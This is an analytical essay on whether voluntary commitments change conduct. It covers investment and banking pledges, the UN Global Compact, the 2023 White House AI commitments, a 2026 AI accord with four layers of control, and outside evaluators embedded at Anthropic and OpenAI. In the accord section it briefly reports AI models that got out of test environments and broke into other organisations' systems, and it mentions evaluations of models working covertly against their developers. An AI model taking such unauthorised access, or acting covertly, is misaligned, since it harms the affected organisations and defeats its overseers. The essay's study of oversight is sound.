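Until 2018, signers did not have to meet any minimum standard. They must now have a responsible investment policy that covers more than half of their assets, staff who carry out the policy, and senior managers who oversee it. If a signer falls short, the PRI works with it for two years, after which the board can vote to remove it under the PRI's *Signatory accountability rules*. The PRI first removed signers in 2020. It says it worked with 389 signers that fell short between 2018 and September 2024, and that 87% of them then met the requirements.

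Some of those firms presumably wrote a policy or assigned staff to it because the PRI was checking, which is a change in conduct. Others may only have filled in the survey badly the first time, since the PRI relies on what signers report. A firm can also meet all the requirements without changing its portfolio, because they concern policies and staff rather than investments.

The PRI does not claim that a signature guarantees much. In IR Impact's *Maintaining responsible investment standards* (2018), its representative called the principles "aspirational, not dogmatic" and said the organisation would not let members use the PRI as a kitemark, or seal of quality. But signers advertise their membership on websites and in marketing material, and clients seem to respond.

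### What changed at American funds

*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) studied 448 actively managed American mutual funds run by 86 firms that signed the Principles for Responsible Investment. Quarterly flows of new money into a fund were higher by 4.9% of its assets in the six quarters after signing than in the quarters before.

Over six quarters that comes to about 30% of the fund's original size. The average fund in the sample charged 1.04% a year, so a fund of $100 million would earn roughly $300,000 more in annual fees, far more than the PRI's membership fee. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 8% a quarter. It also compares signers with their own past, so it may include the effect of a wider marketing campaign started at the same time. Kim and Yoon note that research on the fund-rating company Morningstar found a much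 smaller advantage for funds with its top sustainability rating, about 1.1% a quarter over those with the lowest. They concede that their own figure may be larger because their setting is less well controlled.

The funds' portfolios hardly changed. Kim and Yoon scored each fund by the average ESG rating of its shares, weighted by the size of each holding. The average fund scored 4.7 on the ratings firm MSCI's ten-point scale, and signing changed that by −0.04 points (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.02). Scores from two other providers showed no improvement either. Signers did not move towards highly rated companies, and the companies they kept for two years did not improve. On social issues, signers voted with management more often than before.

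To account for selection, Kim and Yoon matched signers with non-signing funds of similar size in the same category, and found the same lack of improvement. The result also held when they moved the baseline back by one and then two years, in case funds had cleaned up their portfolios before signing, as states did before accepting the IMF's Article VIII. Signers scored somewhat lower than their matches before signing, so the funds that signed were not the more responsible ones.

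ESG scores are a poor measure, though. Across the funds in the study, scores from MSCI and a rival provider, Sustainalytics, had a correlation of only 0.07, so they hardly agreed. A fund might also use its own research or press companies in private, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could observe neither. Still, they looked at three sets of ESG scores, as well as purchases, sales and votes, and a serious change in a fund's approach would probably have shown up in at least one of these.

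Kim and Yoon did find improvement among "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer model and can easily add an ESG score to the formula. These funds bought more highly rated shares after signing. But Kim and Yoon crudely counted any fund with more than 100 holdings as a quant fund. They also tested five characteristics in search of an exception, so the finding may be partly due to chance.

The PRI removed no signers during the years Kim and Yoon studied, so their results describe it before anyone had lost membership for doing too little. Kim and Yoon point out that the PRI announced its first removals a few months after the press covered their findings in 2020, and suggest that its monitoring had been insufficient until then. The timing is weak evidence that the criticism caused the removals, because the PRI's board had approved the rules in December 2017 and the first two-year period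 was due to end in 2020 anyway.

### American signers and the rest

Mutual funds are only one kind of investor, and the United States may be an unusual place to test the PRI. Gibson Brandon and colleagues compared the portfolios of signers and non-signers among institutional investors in many countries. Outside the United States, signers had better ESG scores than non-signers. American signers' scores were at best similar to those of American non-signers, and were worse if the signers had recently performed poorly, sold mainly to the general public or joined late.

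One would expect this if some firms signed to win clients. A manager with poor recent returns needs another selling point, and members of the public are less able than a pension fund to check what a manager does. The University of Geneva's summary of the research lists commercial motives among the reasons, along with uncertainty about fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' interests. An American manager may worry that a client will sue if the manager gives up returns for the sake of the environment.

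The better scores outside the United States are the most favourable result for the PRI, but they may reflect who chose to sign more than any effect of signing. European investors who already cared about ESG issues had good reason to join. Kim and Yoon also criticised an early version of the study for comparing signers with all non-signers rather than a matched group. The two studies also disagree about late joiners, as Kim and Yoon found that early signers scored no better than late ones.

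A more promising defence of the PRI is that its yearly disclosures help clients find managers who take ESG issues more seriously, and so direct money towards them, as Ceccarelli and colleagues argue in *Catering through transparency* (2023). If they are right, the reports help to distinguish these managers from other signatories, which the signature alone does not do. This would reward managers for doing more than the minimum, provided that their answers are accurate. In the earlier model of signing, part of the benefit would then depend on conduct and not just on joining.

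### Banks' net-zero pledges

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) launched in 2021 with UN backing. Its members promised to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set 2030 targets for the sectors where it could make the most difference, such as oil and gas or power generation. The targets covered "financed emissions", the emissions of the companies a bank lends to.

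Banks in the alliance had to publish their progress and, within four years, get a third party to validate their targets. These rules were stricter than those of most climate initiatives, but the outside verification covered only the targets. It was unclear whether a bank would be penalized for missing a target, although the alliance could remove a bank that failed to report.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested the pledges with the European Central Bank's register of business loans, which includes nearly every company in the euro area that owes a bank more than €25,000. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined. Their assets averaged €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the others. As with Responsible Care, those more involved in polluting industries were more likely to sign. Mining, which here includes coal, oil and gas, received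 1.39% of the signatories' worldwide lending, compared with 0.47% at other banks.

Banks also appeared to gain from joining. After the alliance began, the overall MSCI rating of banks that joined rose by about 0.6 of a notch (a notch is one step, such as from AA to AAA), and their environmental score by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. However, the comparison included only banks that joined, so these increases would include any general rise in ratings.

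To isolate the pledge's effect on lending, the researchers combined three comparisons: before and after joining, signers and non-signers, and targeted and other sectors. If a bank's lending to steelmakers falls by 3% after it joins while its lending to retailers rises by 2%, the gap is 5 percentage points. If banks that never joined show the same gap, the researchers would attribute none of it to the pledge. In the strictest version, they also compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same year. If a steelmaker needs less credit, lending by all its banks should fall, and this comparison avoids attributing that fall to the pledge.

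| Outcome | Change after joining, compared with non-signers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to companies in targeted sectors | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
| Interest rates for those companies | −0.02 points | −0.08 to +0.05 points |
| Worldwide lending to mining | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Project loans for renewable power | +9% | −27% to +62% |
| Emissions of borrowers | −1.4% | −7.2% to +4.7% |

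The first result is the most convincing, because if the pledges had cut lending to the targeted sectors by even 3%, the study should have detected it. Signers were also about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a sector they had targeted.

In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that banks that signed had reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but that banks without a pledge had done much the same. Without this comparison group, a signer could have presented its reduction as a promise kept.

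Many banks say they would rather help polluting companies change than stop lending to them, because the world still needs steel and transport. The researchers therefore checked whether companies became more likely to set their own climate targets after their main lender joined, and found that they did not. They also found no clear reduction in the verified emissions of 844 companies in the European Union's carbon market.

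These tests are less conclusive than the one on lending. Sastry and colleagues say that their estimates rule out even moderate effects, but their results are compatible with a 7% cut in emissions and a very large increase in renewable power. The data also end in 2023, about two years after most of the banks joined, while the banks' first targets were for 2030. A steelmaker that decided in 2022 to replace a furnace would still have been using the old one when the data ended. The study is good evidence that banks did not quickly move their money, but weaker evidence that they had no influence on borrowers.

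By contrast, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026) found in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* that when banks made climate commitments, high-emission companies that already depended on those banks received less credit. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies. Differences in the borrowers' financial risk did not explain the reduction in credit. The companies took on less debt, invested less and shrank.

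Both results may be right. Syndicated loans make up less than 15% of the lending portfolios Sastry and colleagues examined, and banks may apply a climate policy first to large, visible borrowers. The studies also define commitments and polluters differently. Sastry and colleagues used each bank's own list of target sectors, partly because companies' voluntary emissions figures are unreliable. So some evidence suggests that a climate commitment can change what a bank does, at least in one part of its business.

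But even Kacperczyk and Peydró found that the companies' emissions did not fall afterward. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don’t match the numbers*, a review of a lecture by Kacperczyk, explains that companies treated the banks' demands as a cost of doing business. A bank that drops a polluter can report lower financed emissions and keep its promise even if the polluter's emissions don't fall.

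Banks may also have commercial reasons to finance cleaner industry. *The Economics of Net Zero Banking* (Morse and Sastry, 2025) reviews research that links green investment to growth in lending and higher profits. This makes it more plausible that banks will keep some of their promises, but also that they would have done the same without making them.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

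The alliance had trouble keeping its members even before the political climate turned against it. In 2022 some large American banks threatened to leave over strict limits on fossil fuels set by Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges. By February 2023 the alliance had dropped those requirements, and Triodos, a Dutch signatory bank, said publicly that it was disappointed. In 2024 the head of JPMorgan Chase told shareholders that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly in the future".

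The UN-backed climate banking alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American politicians argued that banks broke competition law by jointly agreeing on climate goals. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, members began to leave, first in the United States and then in Canada (ESG Dive, 2025).

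In April 2025 the remaining members voted for more flexible rules to make membership easier. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* describes the new rules as a relaxed stance on alignment with the Paris climate agreement. In August the steering group proposed replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that ran the alliance's secretariat, presented this as the best way to keep supporting banks around the world. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

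The earlier model of signing helps explain why looser rules did not save the alliance. Looser rules make a promise easier to keep, but by then membership itself had become a liability for American banks. A bank in that position leaves even if the promise is no burden. Unlike states that accepted the IMF's Article VIII, which could not withdraw, a bank could leave the alliance just when its promise was being tested.

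Some banks kept their climate targets after leaving the alliance. In early 2025 Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported that Wells Fargo had abandoned its goals for 2030 and 2050, while the other five major American banks still had theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that has long criticised the banks, considered these internal targets far more important than membership, though too weak to meet global climate goals. It is mildly encouraging that the targets survived, but if Sastry and colleagues are right that they had little effect on lending, the banks gave up little by keeping them.

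The Invading Sea (2025), a news site about climate change, attributes the departures more to business than to politics. Lending to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024, before most of the departures. Some European banks had sharply cut their funding of fossil fuels, but other banks and private lenders took over the business. The alliance's standards had also become more demanding over time. These changes explain why banks were unhappy with their promises, but the timing suggests that politics determined when they left.

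Asset managers had a similar group, Net Zero Asset Managers, which suspended its activities in January 2025 after BlackRock, the largest firm in the industry, left. When the group resumed them in February 2026, it no longer required members to set interim targets for 2030, according to Investment Magazine's *PRI turns 20 as responsible investment enters a contested era* (2026). The same article reports that the PRI has cut its reporting requirements to stay relevant to its signers.

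### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies of every kind to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment. It is one of the largest programmes of its type. According to a critical post on the LSE blog, more than 16,000 chief executives in 161 countries have made the commitment. In return, a company can associate itself with the UN. Critics call misuse of this privilege "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

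Companies in the UN Global Compact assess themselves, and nobody independently checks whether they follow its principles. The Compact relies mainly on learning and shared norms, so it is a good test of whether members keep their promises when nobody monitors or punishes them, a question that had divided scholars of Responsible Care. *"Bluewashing" the firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) used the Compact to study that question.

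If monitoring is essential, members without it can be expected to do what is cheap and skip what is expensive. A company can publish a human rights policy in a few weeks, for example, but changing how its suppliers treat their workers may take years and a lot of money. In *The United Nations global compact*, a companion article from the same year, Berliner and Prakash concluded that the Compact had not shown it could produce improvements across the board, beyond what members would have done anyway. They still hoped that better rules could align members' incentives with the programme's goals.

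The Compact can remove companies that stop reporting on their progress. This excludes members who do nothing, but a company can stay by writing a report, which is one of the easiest of its commitments to meet. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) examined when companies can treat a supplier's membership as a sign that it will be open about its environmental and social impacts. Removing companies that don't report may make that sign more reliable, even if it reveals little about conditions in the supplier's factories.

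Defenders of the Compact reply that its low bar may be deliberate. An article summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations Global Compact* argues that easy entry attracted enough members to give the Compact authority, and that a written commitment at least exposes a company to scrutiny. Georg Kell, who then led the Compact, went further and made the claim that gives Deen's (2010) interview with him its title, *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*. He may have been right about famous brands, which journalists and campaigners watch closely. Most of the Compact's thousands of members attract no such attention, so they risk very little by signing and carrying on as before.

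## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Unlike most members of the Global Compact, the leading AI developers attract a lot of attention. Only a few companies build the most capable models, journalists and researchers follow them closely, and the White House has twice announced their promises. If publicity can get companies to keep non-binding commitments, it should do so for these developers.

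### Eight promises in three rounds

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The first two commitments concerned product safety. Signers promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do, and to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other. The next two concerned security. Signers would protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws. Under the last four, signers would mark audio and images made by AI, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study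 risks to society, and help apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

In July these promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signer's own most powerful model.

The White House said the companies would start immediately. But the three-page document set no dates, did not define compliance, and assigned nobody to check it. Signers had to publish reports about their models, but not about how they were carrying out the commitments. The companies said they would keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments remained in place.

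### Thirty questions for 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most thorough check of these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published up to 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for every indicator these documents showed it had met. They did not consider news reports, leaks or outside research.

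Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). About half of the combinations finally received a point, so random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, and the scorers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team discussed the other 117 until it agreed. Any single point is therefore open to argument, though the averages are probably more reliable.

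One indicator shows why the scorers disagreed so often. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company's documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Adobe got no point because it described an AI ethics engineering team but didn't make clear what power the team had. Amazon got no point for training employees in fairness and privacy, and neither did Anthropic for saying that speeding up safety work was a key goal. Google and Inflection each got the point because they built safety assessments into their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users.

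Only two of the 16 companies met this indicator, and OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, did not. The White House had not explained what "empowering" meant, so the researchers had to decide, and a more lenient scorer might have accepted Adobe's team.

On average, companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple was last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

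| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images made by AI | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Studying risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

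The overall average of 53.3% comes from the body of the paper, while the abstract gives 52%, 53% or 54% depending on the version. For the commitment on model weights, every version of the abstract gives 17%, but the body gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks for this commitment in the paper's charts and zero in the text. The table uses 17%, which matches the text, where eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Palantir's three points change the overall average by less than one percentage point.

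### What the scores measure

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise without publishing anything about it. This is quite likely for model weights, since a detailed description of a company's security would also help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators.

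The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a company has to advertise such rewards to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, but had not said whether the programme covered its AI systems.

Other scores were probably too generous. Half of the companies did not make audio or image models, but the researchers gave them full points on the commitment to mark the output of such models. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. If that commitment were excluded, the average for all companies would fall from 53% to about 47%. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all 16 belonged to a consortium set up by a government agency. Every company got another point for reporting what its models could do, although such reports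 are hard to distinguish from advertising.

The researchers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if their other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

Even without these problems, the scores would not show whether signing had changed the companies' conduct, because the researchers did not score the companies before they signed or score any company that had not signed. Their search went back to January 2023, six months before the first signatures, so companies could earn points for things they had done before making any promise. The 33/50 programme had a similar rule, which counted participants' earlier pollution cuts towards its target.

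Some of the conduct began after the companies signed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, then a new government body, test their models before and after release. This earned them the point for sharing information with government. The 2023 commitments may have helped bring about these agreements, but the other 14 companies had made the same promise and none got the point.

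*MIT Technology Review* had run a simpler check on the first anniversary of the commitments, asking the seven original signers what they had done. Six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as evidence of progress on red-teaming, marking AI content and safety research, with less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. Their own findings were broadly the same, but the magazine had no baseline either.

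### Early signers and members of the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off date, and two extra months are unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments, which would make the gap a selection effect.

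The gap is even larger between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and the other companies. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Comparing early signers with later ones is almost the same as comparing Forum members with non-members, because six of the seven early signers are also the six members of the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, signed in July but did not join. It scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company cannot settle the matter, but its score does not support the idea that signing early improved conduct.

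Part of the second gap comes from how the researchers awarded points. Members of the Forum passed two indicators on sharing information largely because they were members, and these account for about 5 of the 34 points. The indicators also suit companies that build advanced models. Some of the other companies mostly do not develop their own models, so they had little to report about protecting model weights or red-teaming.

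Membership may also have helped companies keep their promises. The Forum publishes technical guidance partly to help them do so, including guidance on the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. But large developers with safety staff were more likely to join the Forum. Since all 16 companies had signed, neither gap shows how much signing itself contributed.

### Six companies and four layers of control

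On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and scored fairly well, did not sign the accord.

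Three of the signers had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test.

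The accord is two pages long. In it, each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they follow human intentions) and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. It will empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. And it will have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

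The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the accord's text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

At first nobody was responsible for following up on the accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that when Trump announced a government task force on AI in early October, nothing he released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. That changed when the task force first met on 15 October and set up a working group, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to implement the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton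 said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, but both already had that job, and they enforce existing law rather than the accord.

On 3 December the task force met the signers again and they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By when |
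|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for monitoring their models | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord remained non-binding, as Semafor noted in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But a government body was now asking the signers to take specific steps by specific dates, which had not happened with the commitments of 2023. This attention may not last, because the task force was set up for 120 days. If that period began with its first meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline.

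### Would the accord be easier to check?

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise enough that everyone knows what counts as keeping them, targeted at companies that can carry them out, and open to public verification.

The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about what companies must have in place. A company either has an external auditor or does not, and since December there has been a deadline for having one. The accord is much less precise about what the team, the auditor and the committee must achieve, and it uses the word "empower" again with no more explanation than in 2023. The companies will also meet to agree on standards among themselves, but nothing published by early December showed how demanding these would be. A company might therefore meet the standards without changing much, as with the minimum requirements of the Principles for Responsible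 Investment.

The 2026 accord suits its signers better than the 2023 commitments did. It concerns companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and no signer resembles Palantir, which promised in 2023 to protect model weights although it mostly worked with other companies' models. But all six companies, including Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, make the same four promises. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made by AI were more specific. Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

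The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding outside audits to verify compliance. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. An audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach, though the company may lose much less if only its directors find out than if its customers and regulators do. The board might still act on a bad report, since directors have their own reputations to protect.

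The accord's effect also depends heavily on what the auditor does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. AVERI, a research institute that develops AI audit standards, has defined four levels of assurance an audit can provide, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A signer could hire an auditor for any of the four, or for something weaker, and still meet the deadline. Responsible Care's compulsory audits, for example, checked procedures rather than pollution and had no clear effect.

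Even a thorough auditor would struggle with parts of the audit. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing single models to systems of several agents. An auditor can more easily check whether a company has monitoring and whether staff respond to its alarms, which is closer to what the accord describes.

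### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signers had already promised something more demanding. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same for his company on 12 September. Evaluators inside a company can follow a model's training and question the people responsible for it, while outside testers usually see only a nearly finished model.

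Earlier promises of outside testing had mixed results. In 2023 several leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had allowed any testing before release.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has an obvious reason not to upset a partner, though it may still do careful work.

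Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, is stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its own findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot stop publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in predefined categories. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that METR can say publicly that something is missing.

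METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need approval to publish. Punto Informatico also reports that evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. It is unclear how Accenture could meet this requirement.

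OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, describes their terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR had proposed |
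| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

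thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. The projects are brief, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. On the terms he describes, this is hard to dispute. Altman promised the access of an employee, and few employees need a negotiated agreement to speak to a colleague. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may come closer. Transluce expects broader access in a second project in early 2027.

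OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October adds to the doubts. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

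### Did the accord change anything by December?

OpenAI said its four agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. thezvi calls the claim plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge of 12 September. Punto Informatico treats Anthropic's arrangement with METR as fulfilling both Amodei's pledge and the accord.

The accord can hardly have done much to cause either, because both companies had promised to bring in evaluators more than two weeks before they signed it. They also had other reasons to act. They had to answer for models that had broken into other organisations' systems, and researchers had been leaving Anthropic and warning about the dangers of AI.

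OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators well before it signed the accord. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among those that had helped test its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, describes its approach. If the accord requires only that a company work with an external evaluator, OpenAI arguably met that requirement more than a year before it signed.

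The depth of access is new, however. In 2025 outside evaluators mostly tested models before release. METR can now examine saved versions of a model from different stages of training and records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This is a real change in OpenAI's conduct, and it came just after the company made a public promise. But the incidents and the promises came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of the incidents may well have caused both the promise and the change.

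The other four signers would provide a better test because they had made no such pledge in September. If a company that had never let outsiders examine its controls hires an auditor by 31 December, the accord is more likely to be the cause. The signers agreed on this deadline only in December, which suggests that some of them had not yet hired an auditor.

### Speed, flexibility and who sets the terms

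Supporters of the accord prefer cooperation to regulation. On the day of the signing, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a decision to keep self-regulation.

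Speed is a serious argument for this approach because models improve considerably within a year. OpenAI signed with its evaluators seven weeks after the accord, and by nine weeks the government had dates for all four layers. A legislature would have found it hard to pass a law in that time, let alone put it into effect.

Flexibility matters too, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI developer, and a law passed in 2026 might have locked in a poor method. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 commitments, agree that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims beyond reducing their legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen quite different arrangements. After a year it may be clear which one uncovers more problems, and a law could then require it.

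But companies also used that flexibility to decide how much outsiders could see. OpenAI could give less access than Altman had promised because nobody could hold it to his word. CNBC reports that critics compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. The arrangement also left open who would pay the evaluators, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, regards as the central problem. Most evaluators are small non-profits that may be unable to keep up with the number of new models without the companies' money, but taking it gives them a reason to be lenient.

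Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have taken significant action. This could delay a law that would have done more. Supporters can reply that the accord mentions later legislation, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista. The case for starting with a voluntary trial is weaker if the government does not intend to act on what it learns.

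Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic then decides how to respond.

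## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the safety frameworks that followed

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. When an evaluator finds such a capability in a model, the framework should already have settled much of the decision about whether to keep training the model, release it or stop. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eight months later, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would have one.

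### What the companies signed

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined later.

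Signers agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each framework to set thresholds, or levels of risk that the company would not tolerate unless it could reduce them. Each company also had to explain how it would check whether a model was near a threshold and what it would do if it was. Signers promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also repeated, almost item by item, the White House commitments of 2023.

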